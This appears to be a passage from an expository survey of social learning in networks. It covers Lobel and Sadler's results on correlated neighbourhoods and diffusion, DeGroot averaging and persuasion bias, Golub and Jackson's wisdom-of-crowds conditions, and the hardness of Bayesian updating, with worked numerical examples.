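In *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026) look for fixed networks in which almost everyone learns from bounded signals when people act in random order. Their agents know both the network and the order, so there is no network uncertainty. In a "celebrity" network, many ordinary people are connected only to a small group of celebrities. Most people who act before the first celebrity have nobody to copy, so she sees many independent signals and passes on what she has learned. Almost everyone can also learn in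 a network where everyone sees everyone if "guinea pigs", who have only one contact each, are attached to a few of its members.

Such networks tolerate the loss of a few people. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, averaged over all orders, removing any four other people raises her error rate to at most 5%. In one order out of five she would have acted before all four anyway, and her error rate in those cases can't exceed 5% without pushing the average above 1%. Networks designed for one order can be much more fragile. One such network stops working when signals become *more* accurate than about 79%, because several people who used to supply independent evidence start copying the same well-informed neighbour.

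### How far the theorems apply to real learners

The result about networks without expanding observations holds however the agents reason. Its proof compares them with someone who sees the first *K* agents' signals directly, and no one can do better than that by interpreting those agents' guesses. The failures with bounded signals, by contrast, depend on people sensibly ignoring their own evidence. If people always guessed the colour of their own ball, an onlooker who saw all their guesses could learn the truth.

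The positive theorem asks the most of people. It requires them to know how everyone's contacts were chosen and how strong signals tend to be, and to trust their neighbours exactly as much as equilibrium warrants. On the line, the hundredth agent has to know that her predecessor is wrong about 1% of the time. Suppose that everyone instead treats the previous person as someone who guessed alone, with an error rate of 25%. An agent whose predecessor is really wrong with probability *e* then has an error rate of

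$$(1-e)\times\frac{1}{16}+e\times\frac{9}{16}=\frac{1}{16}+\frac{e}{2}$$

This settles at 12.5%, with the same signals and the same network that take Bayesians to zero.

Experimental subjects also seem to trust their predecessors too little. Kariv (2005), in *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, found that people who saw only their immediate predecessor's choice imitated it less often than the theory predicts. A generalised Bayesian model described behaviour well when people saw all earlier choices, but it did not fit this case.

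Agents can also make many mistakes even when aggregation occurs. On the line, Bayesians make about three mistakes on average among the first 100 agents, five among the first 1,000 and twelve among the first million, and the expected total is infinite. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, show that for signals like these, no policy of revealing or concealing past choices can make the expected total finite unless it also pays agents to act on their own signals. They also describe other researchers' finding that the total is finite when agents slightly underrate the strength of one another's signals. These agents go against the crowd more often, which reveals strong signals that a Bayesian's choice would have hidden.

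All these theorems assume that the state stays fixed as the line grows. According to *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024), observing others is worth much less when the state can change, because society can respond only if people regularly act on fresh information. A consensus can persist after the state has changed, and more precise private signals sometimes make it last longer.

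Independent draws describe the strangers a person happens to see with a smartphone better than they describe friends, whose ties are usually mutual and often form tight groups. *Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2021) models how people in large random networks decide whether to adopt an innovation. When links run in only one direction, every direct and indirect link helps people learn. They learn less when links are mutual or when the network contains cliques (groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else).

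## Bayesian learning when an agent's contacts carry news about the rest of the network

Under the last section's assumption, an agent who discovered whom she could see learned nothing about whom anyone else had seen. Lobel and Sadler drop this assumption, and their restaurant queue illustrates why it matters. Suppose that on half of evenings the customers come by tour bus and see only their guide's choice, and that on other evenings they arrive one at a time and each sees the person in front. How the customers arrive determines everyone's neighbourhood, so the neighbourhoods are correlated. A customer who sees the guide knows that the rest of the queue followed him too. One who sees the person in front of her knows that there was no bus. A passer-by who sees only the queue can't tell whether there was a bus. All three began with the same beliefs and reason correctly, but they disagree about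 how much evidence the queue contains.

As before, agents guess in order whether the state is 0 or 1. They now share a prior over whole networks, which gives a probability for every possible combination of neighbourhoods. Each agent learns her own neighbourhood and updates her beliefs about everyone else's. This updating is demanding, since ten agents can form about 35 trillion different networks. Because they share a prior, agents disagree about the network only when they see different parts of it.

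### The expert benchmark

Aggregation is a hard standard to meet when signals have limited strength. Lobel and Sadler imagine a new product that most consumers know nothing about, while a few understand it and are 95% sure whether it is worth buying. If everyone eventually makes the right choice 95% of the time, aggregation has failed, but most people are far better off than they would have been alone. Lobel and Sadler use diffusion, the weaker standard from the last section, to separate such outcomes from worse ones. Its benchmark is an imaginary expert who always receives one of the strongest signals.

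Let $\underline\beta$ and $\overline\beta$ be the lowest and highest private beliefs in state 1 that a signal can produce. The expert always holds one or the other. Her beliefs have to average out to the prior of one half, which fixes the probability *w* that she holds the higher one, and so the probability β* that she guesses correctly:

$$w=\frac{1/2-\underline\beta}{\overline\beta-\underline\beta},\qquad \beta^*=w\,\overline\beta+(1-w)(1-\underline\beta)$$

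Formally, diffusion means that

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P(x_n=\theta)\ \ge\ \beta^*$$

If private beliefs range from 49% to 99%, the expert is right only 52% of the time, because she can hold the 99% belief in just 2% of cases. With unbounded private beliefs, the expert is never wrong, so diffusion and aggregation are the same. If all signals are equally strong, as the balls are, diffusion is trivial, since anyone can match the expert by relying on their own signal alone. Lobel and Sadler count a network as diffusing information only if diffusion occurs for every distribution of signals.

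By their Theorem 1, a network with independent neighbourhoods diffuses information if and only if it has expanding observations. Herds like Banerjee's therefore diffuse information but fail to aggregate it. More generally, an informational cascade can start only after diffusion has occurred, because even someone with the strongest possible signal must find the social evidence at least as convincing as that signal. In the cascade with the balls, the crowd was right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the expert.

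*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends this guarantee to any number of states and actions. It replaces the expert's success rate with the worst average payoff that agents can have once their own signals have stopped being useful. This payoff is never lower than the expert's and can be much higher. For example, agents who can choose any number between 0 and 1 and want to be close to the state eventually learn it completely, even from weak signals. Kartik and colleagues still assume independent neighbourhoods, because otherwise copying a neighbour may be less safe than his overall record suggests.

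With correlation, the condition of expanding observations also guarantees less. In one of Lobel and Sadler's examples, some agents are loners, who see nobody. The probability of being a loner halves each time another one appears, and everyone else sees only the most recent loner. Observations expand because later agents see later and later loners, yet nobody draws on more than two signals. With the signal distributions from the last section, in which an agent acting alone is wrong 25% of the time, the error rate stays at 18.75% forever.

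The condition that rules this out concerns an agent's *personal subnetwork*, $\hat B(n)$, which contains everyone whose choice could have reached her directly or through others. A network has *expanding subnetworks* if, for every number *K*,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}Q\big(|\hat B(n)|<K\big)=0$$

Theorem 2 shows that this condition is necessary for diffusion. When it fails, some agents have too few signals no matter how late they act, and even complete knowledge of the network would not help them. The condition is not sufficient, and Lobel and Sadler build three well-connected networks in which diffusion still fails.

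### A well-informed neighbour whom nobody can pick out

In the first network, agents act in blocks that double in size. Each block contains one loner in a random position. Everyone else in the block sees the same two members of the previous block, its loner and one of its connected members. A chain of connected people therefore runs from almost every agent back to the start. Each agent knows how the network was formed and which two people she sees, but not which of them is the loner.

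If the two agree, she can safely give their choice a lot of weight. If they disagree, each is equally likely to be the loner, so their choices cancel out and she has only her own signal. Suppose that connected members of the previous block are wrong with probability *e*. Their guesses and the loner's are independent once the state is fixed, so the two neighbours disagree with probability 1/4 + *e*/2, and in those cases she is wrong a quarter of the time. Adding her mistakes when they agree gives her error rate:

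$$e'=\frac14\left(\frac14+\frac e2\right)+\frac{3e(1-e)}{4(3-2e)}$$

This settles at about 9.9% over successive blocks. It would fall to zero if agents could tell which neighbour was the loner. A planner who saw the network could solve the problem by naming one person in each block.

This resembles the failure in the last section, where people saw guesses without names. Here they know who made each guess but not whose guesses that person had seen.

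The failure depends on each agent seeing only one connected member besides the loner. Suppose each agent saw two connected members and the loner, and followed the majority. If each connected member is wrong with probability *e*, and both are wrong together with probability *c*, the majority is wrong with probability *c* + (*e* − *c*)/2, which is never more than *e*. Using her own signal as well would bring an agent's error probability below *e*, so the error rate would again fall to zero, even if no one learned who the loner was.

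### Bayesians who look overconfident

The second network is a line that may be broken. With probability one half, everyone sees the person just before her, and information diffuses as usual. Otherwise, block *i*, which has $2^i$ members, contains a run of *i* + 1 consecutive agents at a random position. The run begins with a loner, and each later member sees the person just before her. Everyone outside the run sees the last member of the previous block's run.

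Block 20 has about a million members and a run of 21. A member outside the run sees somebody far back in the order, so she knows the line is broken. The 20 people who follow the loner see their immediate predecessors, as they would on an unbroken line. All million members would see this if the line were unbroken, but only 20 see it if the line is broken, so each of the 20 concludes, at odds of about 50,000 to 1, that the line is unbroken.

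On an unbroken line, someone so far along would have an extremely reliable predecessor, so each of the 20 copies hers unless her own signal can outweigh a belief of about 99.999%. But her predecessor is actually at most 19 steps away from a person who guessed alone. Almost nobody in the run uses her own signal, so the last member is wrong about 25% of the time, just as the loner is. Most people in the next block see that last member. They know the line is broken, allow for the 25% error rate and are wrong 18.75% of the time. People in the block after theirs don't benefit from this improvement because they observe a different run, which starts from a new loner.

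If the members of the run had known that the line was broken, the last of them would have been wrong only about 4% of the time, and longer runs would have done even better. A planner could achieve this just by announcing the break.

Lobel and Sadler call this "failure due to overconfidence", though they stress that the agents are Bayesians and not misguided. The 20 are well calibrated, because the line really is unbroken in all but about one in 50,000 of the cases in which a member of block 20 sees her predecessor. Someone who watched only broken lines would still conclude that people trust their neighbours far too much. The expected loss to each of the 20 from this rare mistake is small, but two million people in the next block depend on the last of them. This isn't a cascade, because everyone in the run still has a small chance of following her own signal, and most of the population knows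 the truth about the line.

### Many neighbours and one hidden source

In the third network, some agents, called listeners here, see only agent 1. Everyone else sees all earlier listeners but not agent 1. The probability of becoming a listener halves with each new listener, so there are only about 20 by the millionth agent.

If agent 1 was right, most listeners agree with him and a late agent does well. If he was wrong, the listeners' own signals tend to contradict what he told them. For some distributions of signals, these signals exactly offset his influence, and each listener is equally likely to choose 0 or 1. A late agent who sees an even split can tell that agent 1 was wrong, but not what he chose, because the split would be even in either state. More listeners make her surer of his mistake but give her no information about the state, so she has to rely on her own signal.

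This failure occurs only if a listener repeats agent 1's mistake with probability exactly one half. Lobel and Sadler give the signals from the last section as an example, but with those signals the probability is 9/16. A slim majority for 0 is then evidence for state 1, and with enough listeners a late agent could learn the state. The probability is exactly one half if, for instance, 23.6% of people receive conclusive proof of the state and the rest have the same signals as before. Agent 1 is then wrong 19.1% of the time, and the error rate of late agents never falls below 19.1% of 19.1%, or about 3.6%.

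A network that only narrowly avoids this failure of learning does almost as badly in practice. To distinguish a 56% majority from a 44% minority at odds of 20 to 1, a late agent would need to see nearly a hundred listeners, and there would not be that many until more than $10^{28}$ people had acted.

Lobel and Sadler attribute all three failures to differences in what agents know about the network. That is hard to accept here, because a late agent already knows that each of her neighbours saw only agent 1, so a map of the network would tell her nothing new. She can't see what agent 1, their common source, guessed. Agents in the known networks of Dasaratha and He had the same difficulty. A planner would have to change what people do, for example by ordering the listeners to guess from their own signals alone. The listeners would be wrong more often, but there are few of them, and everyone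 else would see independent evidence.

### Distortion and the positive theorems

Copying a neighbour is safe if the fact that an agent can see him doesn't much change what she should believe about whom he saw. Lobel and Sadler measure this change with *network distortion*. If *E* is the event that a later agent relies on agent *m*, then

$$\delta_m(E)=\sum_h\big|Q(h\mid E)-Q(h)\big|$$

where *h* runs over all possible neighbourhoods of the first *m* agents. The measure goes from 0, when *E* contains no information about earlier links, to 2. On the line that may be broken, seeing one's predecessor late in the order raises the probability of an unbroken line from 50% to almost 100%. It lowers the probability of a broken one by the same amount, so the distortion is about 1.

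In the last section, independence ensured that a neighbour was exactly as reliable when seen as he was on average. With correlated neighbourhoods, the difference can be no larger than the distortion:

$$\big|P(x_m=\theta\mid E)-P(x_m=\theta)\big|\le\delta_m(E)$$

This bound leads to Theorem 3, which concerns the network that remains when each agent keeps a link to only one neighbour. If those neighbours can be chosen so that the remaining network has expanding subnetworks and distortion vanishes for late agents, the original network diffuses information. The proof applies the improvement principle to agents who use only their own signal and their chosen neighbour's guess. Bayesians who use everything they see must do at least as well.

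In *Social Learning*, lecture slides for an MIT course, Sadler calls rationality a very strong assumption but adds that the proofs rest on such simple rules. People could therefore fall well short of full Bayesian reasoning and still learn, as long as they know roughly how reliable the chosen neighbour is.

One dependable chain of contacts is enough for learning, however the rest of the network is correlated. Such a chain exists if, for example, everyone is certain to see the person just before her.

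The theorem also covers *preferential attachment*, a standard model of network growth in which each newcomer sees one earlier agent, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links that agent already has. Neighbourhoods are strongly correlated, because someone whom many people have already seen is likely to be seen again. But distortion is zero, because every newcomer starts with exactly one link, whomever she sees, so her later popularity depends only on what happens after she arrives. An agent who sees agent 57 learns that agent 57 is probably popular, but learns nothing about whom agent 57 saw.

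Subnetworks expand too, since the share of links that go to the first ten agents falls, on average, from 10% for the thousandth agent to 0.3% for the millionth. However, learning is extremely slow. Information passes through even fewer agents than when everyone sees a random predecessor, and the number who must choose before the error rate falls below 1% rises from about $10^{40}$ to roughly $10^{80}$.

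Theorem 4 deals with shocks that affect the whole network, such as an internet outage. In this model, everyone's links depend on a hidden condition with a finite number of possible values. The condition may change from one agent to the next, with each value depending only on the one before, and neighbourhoods are independent given the condition. If observations expand under every value of the condition, information diffuses. An agent may not know which condition her neighbour faced, but the neighbour's accuracy is at least the lowest of a finite number of possible accuracies, and that minimum keeps rising for later agents.

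The broken line also begins with a shock to the whole network, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its links remain correlated even after one knows that the line is broken. The theorem also doesn't help agent 0 in Breza and colleagues' model of doubt about one common source. All the followers she sees listened to a single early agent, so observations don't expand.

### Whether beliefs or links do the damage

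Lobel and Sadler argue that learning fails mainly because people persistently differ in their beliefs about the network, rather than because of its structure. They have a good case if the aim is diffusion, because any network with expanding observations diffuses information when neighbourhoods are independent. In the networks with the unidentified loner and the broken line, telling people about the links would restore learning without changing any of them.

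The argument is much weaker if one cares about how much or how quickly agents learn. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare known networks by how often the last agent chooses correctly. In their simplest example, three people who all know the network receive signals that are 90% accurate, and the third sees the choices of the other two. The third is right 97.2% of the time if the second can't see the first's choice, but only 93.6% of the time if she can, because her choice then reveals less about her own signal.

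They also find that no network shape is best for all signals. When a few people have very strong signals, it can help if everyone sees everyone, because a person who breaks with the crowd then reveals how strong her evidence is. Noguchi and colleagues prove that any pattern of links among the earlier agents is the best one for some priors and signals, provided that the last agent sees all the earlier agents.

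Other losses remain even when everyone knows the network. In the class of networks that Dasaratha and He study, where each generation watches the one before, learning uses at most two signals per generation in the long run, however large the generations are. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) shows that when people interact repeatedly, there is a limit to how fast the slowest learner can learn. This limit is the same for every network and every number of people, so almost all the private information in a very large group is wasted.

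Lobel and Sadler also suggest that it will be hard to capture their failures with simple non-Bayesian models. The line that may be broken allows a direct comparison, using the last section's rule of treating any neighbour as someone who guessed alone. The table gives the error rates of typical late agents:

| | Unbroken line | Broken line |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesians who know which line they are on | near 0% | near 0% |
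| Bayesians who don't know | near 0% | 18.75% |
| People who treat each neighbour as a lone guesser | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The simple rule produces the same error rate on both lines, so it misses the difference between the Bayesians' error rates. A modeller could match the Bayesians' error rate on the broken line with agents who almost always copy, but those agents would also be wrong about 25% of the time on the unbroken line, where the Bayesians are almost never wrong. Lobel and Sadler are right that no fixed degree of trust fits both cases, because the Bayesians' trust depends on what their own position suggests about everyone else's. The simple rule makes fewer errors than the Bayesians on the broken line, because its agents trust one another less and keep using their own signals.

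Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, found that people gained twice as much accuracy from one another in sparse networks as in dense ones. Simple models in which people ignore redundancy predict this difference, which is hard to explain with rational models.

### How common such networks might be

The three networks in which learning fails are artificial. They need blocks that double in size and, in one case, finely balanced signals, and the agents must know all the rules by which the network formed. If each agent had one more contact, learning would succeed in the network with the unidentified loner. On the broken line, a member of the run who saw any outsider's contact would realise her mistake. Lobel and Sadler conclude that diffusion is generally robust. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues find that learning is typically limited in their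 model of noisy messages, even when the network has no special arrangement.

But the positive theorems don't show that people in ordinary networks will learn well. They describe what happens in the limit, which may be unreachable, as it is with preferential attachment. Correlated neighbourhoods are also common. If two friends can see each other's past choices and act at different times, only the one who acts second sees the other's choice, so their neighbourhoods are correlated. Nobody knows how much such links distort learning in practice.

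Lobel and Sadler suggest testing for low distortion by fitting a model known to have it, such as preferential attachment, and checking whether simulated networks resemble the real one. High distortion is harder to establish because it concerns what people believe. Researchers would probably have to ask people about the wider network and see how far their answers differed.

According to *On social networks that support learning* (2020), the celebrity networks of the last section, which are designed for learning, may also stop working when the decision is irrelevant to a minority of people.

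### Visible connections and varied tastes

Lobel and Sadler predict that information should spread better in online networks that display people's connections, beyond the benefit of seeing more of what people do. Their examples only partly support this, because visible links would solve the problems of the unidentified loner and the broken line but not that of the hidden source. Visible links aren't guaranteed to help in other networks either. A Bayesian can't expect to do worse by knowing more about the network, but her choice may then reveal less of her own signal to the people after her, as happened in Noguchi and colleagues' three-person example when one person saw one more choice. The laboratory experiments that vary what people know about the network bear most directly on this prediction.

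They also suggest that people should behave more alike if visible connections lead to more cascades. But information can diffuse without conformity, as it does in one of their networks. Two separate groups each watch only their own members, and a third group sees the latest choice from each. The two groups can settle on opposite actions, and then everyone in the third group follows her own signal forever.

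Knowledge of the network matters differently when people's tastes differ. *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning* (Lobel and Sadler, 2016) allows links to be correlated with tastes. A diner who prefers Japanese food reveals little about quality by choosing a Japanese restaurant, and much more by choosing an Italian one. When people have few contacts, differences in taste make learning harder, and it helps if neighbours have similar tastes (*homophily*). When people have many contacts, varied tastes help, because some people will always choose differently from the majority and reveal their own signals. In a dense cluster with enough variety, agents learn the state even from weak signals, but only if they know that the cluster exists. Two clusters with opposite tastes and no contact can each get stuck in a cascade, but a little communication in both directions prevents this.

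Those results take people's evidence as given. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people's choices determine what evidence there is to share. The paper reports that the value of similar neighbours still depends on how dense the network is, but Lobel and Sadler's finding that they help most in sparse networks no longer holds.

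## Repeated averaging: the DeGroot rule and its Bayesian counterpart

Agents in the sequential models act only once, but friends and colleagues go over the same question many times. In 1974, DeGroot proposed repeated averaging as a way for such a group to reach agreement.

### The rule in matrix form

Let $p_i(t)$ be agent *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds, and let $T_{ij}$ be the weight she gives to agent *j*. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If *T* is the table of all the weights, then

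$$p(t)=T\,p(t-1)=T^t\,p(0)$$

Suppose that three people, A, B and C, stand in a line. A and C talk only to B, and everyone gives equal weight to herself and to each neighbour:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

They are estimating a number, and their private signals are 0, 21 and 0. The table shows how their estimates change and what Bayesians who know the network would report.

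| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, averaging | 0 | 10.5 | 8.75 | 9.04 | 9 |
| B, averaging | 21 | 7 | 9.33 | 8.94 | 9 |
| A and C, Bayesian | 0 | 10.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B, Bayesian | 21 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging leads to consensus from any starting point if the network meets two conditions. It must be *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of attention runs from every agent to every other. It must also be *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all the closed loops of attention. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one agent gives some weight to her own opinion. If nobody on the line did so, A and C would adopt B's opinion while B adopted the average of theirs. Opinions of 0, 21 and 0 would become 21, 0 and 21, and would keep alternating forever.

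The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions. Agent *i*'s weight in it, $s_i$, is her *influence*. One round of averaging doesn't change where the group ends up, so the influences must give the same answer before and after a round, whatever the opinions are. This requires

$$s=sT,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_j=\sum_i s_iT_{ij}$$

The vector *s* is a left eigenvector of *T* with eigenvalue 1, so an agent is influential if influential agents give her a lot of weight. When links are mutual and everyone weights her contacts equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, including herself. On the line these numbers are 2, 3 and 2, so the influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The consensus is 3/7 of 21, which is 9.

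### Right in the first round, wrong after that

If the signals are normally distributed and equally precise, the first round of averaging gives exactly the estimates that Bayes' rule would. After that round, B holds 7, the average of all three signals, and has nothing left to learn. But he then moves to 9.33 because he treats the 10.5 he hears from A and C as new information, although his own signal has half the weight in each of their estimates.

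DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition *persuasion bias*. It gives well-connected people extra influence even if they are no better informed. Bayesians who know the network avoid it. A can tell that B's round-one estimate already contains everything A knows, so she adopts it, and C does the same. Each signal therefore gets a weight of one third.

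The bias reduces this group's accuracy only slightly on average. The squared influences add up to 17/49, so the averagers' consensus is as accurate as 2.9 independent signals, compared with three for the Bayesians. That small gap is hard to close, however. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that averaging makes the best use of a fixed group's information only if the weights meet an exact condition, which Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe as a knife edge.

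DeMarzo and colleagues suggest that persuasion bias could also collapse opinions on many political subjects into a single left–right spectrum. On the line, the gap between A and C halves in every round, while the disagreement between B and the other two shrinks to a sixth. After several rounds, almost all the remaining disagreement is between A at one end and C at the other, with B near the middle. If the three discuss taxes, schools and foreign policy with the same weights, they will line up in the same order, or its reverse, on every issue. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, looked for this pattern in a large survey taken before a French presidential election and found that opinions were far from one-dimensional. The prediction also assumes that people use the same weights on every issue and talk for a long time without fresh news, so the survey may be evidence against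 those assumptions rather than against double-counting.

### Why large groups may learn anyway

Golub and Jackson study averaging in a sequence of ever larger networks, where everyone starts with one independent signal that is correct on average. They show that the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero as the networks grow.

If each signal has variance σ², the consensus has variance

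$$\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$$

The sum of squared influences is at least the square of the largest influence, so one person's lasting influence keeps her error in the consensus. Because the influences add up to 1, the sum is also no greater than the largest influence, so the error in the consensus vanishes when the largest influence does.

When 1,000 people in a line average with equal weights, they reach a consensus more accurate than the average of 999 independent signals. If *n* people are instead connected only through a single hub, the hub's influence is $n/(3n-2)$, which falls only to one third as the group grows. The consensus of a million people in such a network is only about as accurate as the average of nine independent signals. Bayesians who knew the network would lose no information, because the hub would have the average of all the signals after one round and everyone else could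 copy it.

However, the gap between the line's two ends takes roughly 200,000 rounds to halve, whereas differences around the hub halve every round. This fits Golub and Jackson's point that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy.

A leader can also keep too much influence without being anyone's only contact. If everyone else gives her opinion 10% of their weight, her influence is at least 1/11 however large the society is, even if she gives her own opinion no weight. Golub and Jackson prove a general version for small groups that everyone heeds, directly or through others. In the sequential model of Acemoglu and colleagues, Bayesians can learn even when they all see agent 1, whereas averagers never discount the leader's opinion, however many times it reaches them.

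### When A does not know whether C exists

Now suppose that A knows B but is unsure whether B has another neighbour. If they exchange exact estimates, she soon finds out. Her signal is 0, and she learns from B's first report that his is 21. If she were his only neighbour, he would report 10.5 next. He reports 7, so he must have heard from someone else. If that was one person with an equally good signal, the signal was 3 × 7 − 0 − 21 = 0. Even if A doesn't know how many others B has heard from, she can adopt his estimate of 7, because he has already used everything she knows.

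Agent 0, who could not tell which source the crowd had followed, also received exact numbers, but she heard from her neighbours only after they had blended their signals with someone else's. If she had also heard their earlier opinions, she would have had their signals directly and would not have needed the network.

Guesses reveal much less. Suppose the three draw balls from the 70% bag, and A and B draw blue while C draws red. Everyone first guesses the colour of their own ball. B's second guess is "blue" whether or not C exists, because the two blue balls outnumber C's red one. A hears "blue" from B every time and never learns whether there was a third person.

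If A draws blue and B draws red, B's second guess is more informative. Assume that he keeps his first guess when the evidence is balanced. If he switches to "blue", C must exist and must have drawn blue. If he stays with "red", either C drew red or there is no C. Suppose A initially thought C was as likely to exist as not. After seeing B stay with "red", she should give C's existence a probability of one third and blue a probability of 43%. She would give blue 50% if she knew there was no C, and 30% if she knew there was one.

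An experiment could test the two models by telling agents about the wider network. This should change nothing under the DeGroot rule, because its weights are fixed, but a Bayesian should respond whenever the description contains something she could not work out herself. The line with exact estimates would make a poor experiment, because a Bayesian A can detect C without help. Guesses would work better, provided that the experimenter also asks how confident people are, because in this small network A can never do better than repeat B's second guess, and her doubt about C affects only how sure she should be.

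If people responded to the description, that would show that their weights are not fixed, but not that they are Bayesian, since they might have decided to trust B more. If they did not respond, the result would also be ambiguous, because they may understand that the network matters but be unable to do the calculation.

### Bayesians who keep exchanging guesses

The theory of repeated Bayesian learning mostly assumes a known network. In *Bayesian learning in social networks*, Gale and Kariv (2003) let agents choose again in every period after seeing their neighbours' choices. In a suitably connected network, everyone eventually makes the same choice, though their beliefs may differ. For example, when A and B draw blue and C draws red, C starts with "red". Once she sees B stick to "blue", she infers that A drew blue and switches. From then on all three say "blue", but B and C are only 70% sure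 because they know about the red ball, while A, who doesn't, is 84% sure.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the group is right. In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) show that patient Bayesians who each receive a single signal learn the state with high probability, even if every signal is weak, when their network is large, connected and *egalitarian*. A network is egalitarian if nobody observes more than a fixed number of people and if, whenever one person observes another, a short chain of observation leads back from the second to the first.

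Their argument is easiest to follow on an infinite grid where everyone sees four neighbours. Everyone eventually settles on the same action, so by some late date any given person has almost certainly settled on it. Two people can be so far apart that no information from the same source could have reached both by then. Their choices are then independent given the state, yet they nearly always agree. If each were right 90% of the time, they would agree only 82% of the time. To agree 99.9% of the time, each must be right about 99.95% of the time or wrong about that often. Since signals are informative, they must be right.

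Weak signals are enough here, unlike in most sequential networks, because nobody on the grid comes first and distant regions form their views separately.

Mossel and colleagues also show how learning can fail without equality. In one network, a small royal family is visible to the whole public, but only one royal sees a commoner. Members of the public may sensibly abandon their own signals after seeing the royals' first choices. If each of five royals is misled 30% of the time, all five are misled 0.24% of the time, however large the public is. Such a family can also mislead Golub and Jackson's averagers, because they overweight opinions that a Bayesian would discount. The Bayesian public instead fails because people can't recover all the evidence behind a guess from the guess alone. Mossel and colleagues cite concurrent work by Arieli and Mueller-Frank, in which Bayesians learn on any network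 if their actions are detailed enough to reveal their beliefs.

Patience can even be harmful. In a network with a "mad king", the people all choose 0 at first, whatever their signals, because the king threatens to stop passing on what he learns if any of them chooses 1. This loses evidence that impatient agents in the same network would have revealed. Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the king would have a reason to carry out the threat, so this equilibrium may be fragile.

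If people receive a fresh signal in every period, they all learn eventually and the question becomes how fast. A person's error rate falls roughly as $e^{-rt}$, where *r* is her speed of learning. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, prove that in a strongly connected network where people see only one another's actions,

$$r\le 2\,\log\left(\text{largest likelihood ratio of any signal}\right)$$

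The bound on the speed of learning does not depend on the number of people. With signals that are 90% accurate, a thousand people learn no faster than ten who show one another their signals, so at least 99% of the information is wasted. With the 70% balls, a group learns at most about 19 times as fast as one person alone.

The reason resembles a cascade. If the group learned much faster than this, its past choices would become so convincing that everyone would ignore their new signals. Choices would then stop carrying new information, and the group could not keep learning at that speed. *The Social Learning Barrier* describes the same kind of limit. Huang and colleagues checked that the limit also matters early on. On a long line where everyone sees two neighbours, people did worse in each of the first ten periods than a group of five who shared their signals.

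### How hard the Bayesian calculation is

Even those ten periods were difficult to compute. By the tenth, a person's choice on the line can depend on 100 signals, which have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. Huang and colleagues needed an algorithm that exploits the structure of the line. Once the state and a person's own choices are fixed, the choices of her left-hand neighbour are independent of those of her right-hand neighbour. On a grid, information can travel in loops and make the neighbours' choices dependent, and the same calculation appears infeasible.

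Hązła, Jadbabaie, Mossel and Rahimian proved in 2019 that finding a Bayesian's next guess on a known network is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. Approximation doesn't help in the worst case either, because it is just as hard to tell whether the Bayesian should be almost certain of one state or of the other.

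These results concern the worst networks, and some networks, such as the line, are manageable. But the results assume that agents already know who talks to whom. *Learning in Local Networks* describes updating jointly about the state and the network as infeasible for all but the simplest networks. A Bayesian model can therefore set a standard for what people could learn, even if it doesn't plausibly describe how they think.

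### Averaging odds instead of opinions

Simple rules need some justification beyond being simple. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, start from an assumption they call *imperfect recall*. Agents treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a sufficient summary of everything those neighbours have ever seen or heard, and never ask how the beliefs arose. This leaves many possible rules. A further assumption, which Bayes' rule also satisfies, is that an agent's odds between two states depend only on her neighbours' odds between those two states. Together with some milder conditions, it leads to a *log-linear* rule:

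$$\log\frac{P_i'(\text{blue})}{P_i'(\text{red})}=\sum_j w_{ij}\log\frac{P_j(\text{blue})}{P_j(\text{red})}+\log\frac{P(\text{new signal}\mid\text{blue})}{P(\text{new signal}\mid\text{red})}$$

Here $P_j$ is neighbour *j*'s current belief and $P_i'$ is agent *i*'s next belief. If an agent's probability for each state may depend only on her neighbours' probabilities for that state, she updates by the DeGroot rule.

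The two rules differ greatly in how much influence they give confident people. Someone who gives equal weight to beliefs of 50% and 99.9% reaches 75% by averaging probabilities and 97% by averaging log odds. The log-linear rule gives the second person's strong evidence more influence, but it also lets one dogmatist who is certain of "red" overrule everybody.

The group's confidence depends on the sum of each agent's weights. If everyone draws a new ball each round and each agent's weights add up to 1, the group's log odds grow only as fast as those of one person drawing alone, because the agents average their evidence instead of adding it. The group becomes accurate sooner than that person would, but it is underconfident.

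Giving every neighbour a full weight of 1 produces the opposite error. This is the rule in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018), where agents multiply their neighbours' beliefs together by Bayes' rule as if they were independent. Like the DeGroot rule, it is correct in the first round but double-counts signals in later ones. An agent ends up with one copy of a signal for every path by which it could have reached her. On the line of A, B and C, there are only three signals, but B is as confident after two rounds as if he had seen seven, and after ten rounds as if he had seen 8,119. The shares of copies that come from A, B and C settle at about 29%, 41% and 29%. These are close to the DeGroot influences, so the two rules give similar estimates with very different confidence.

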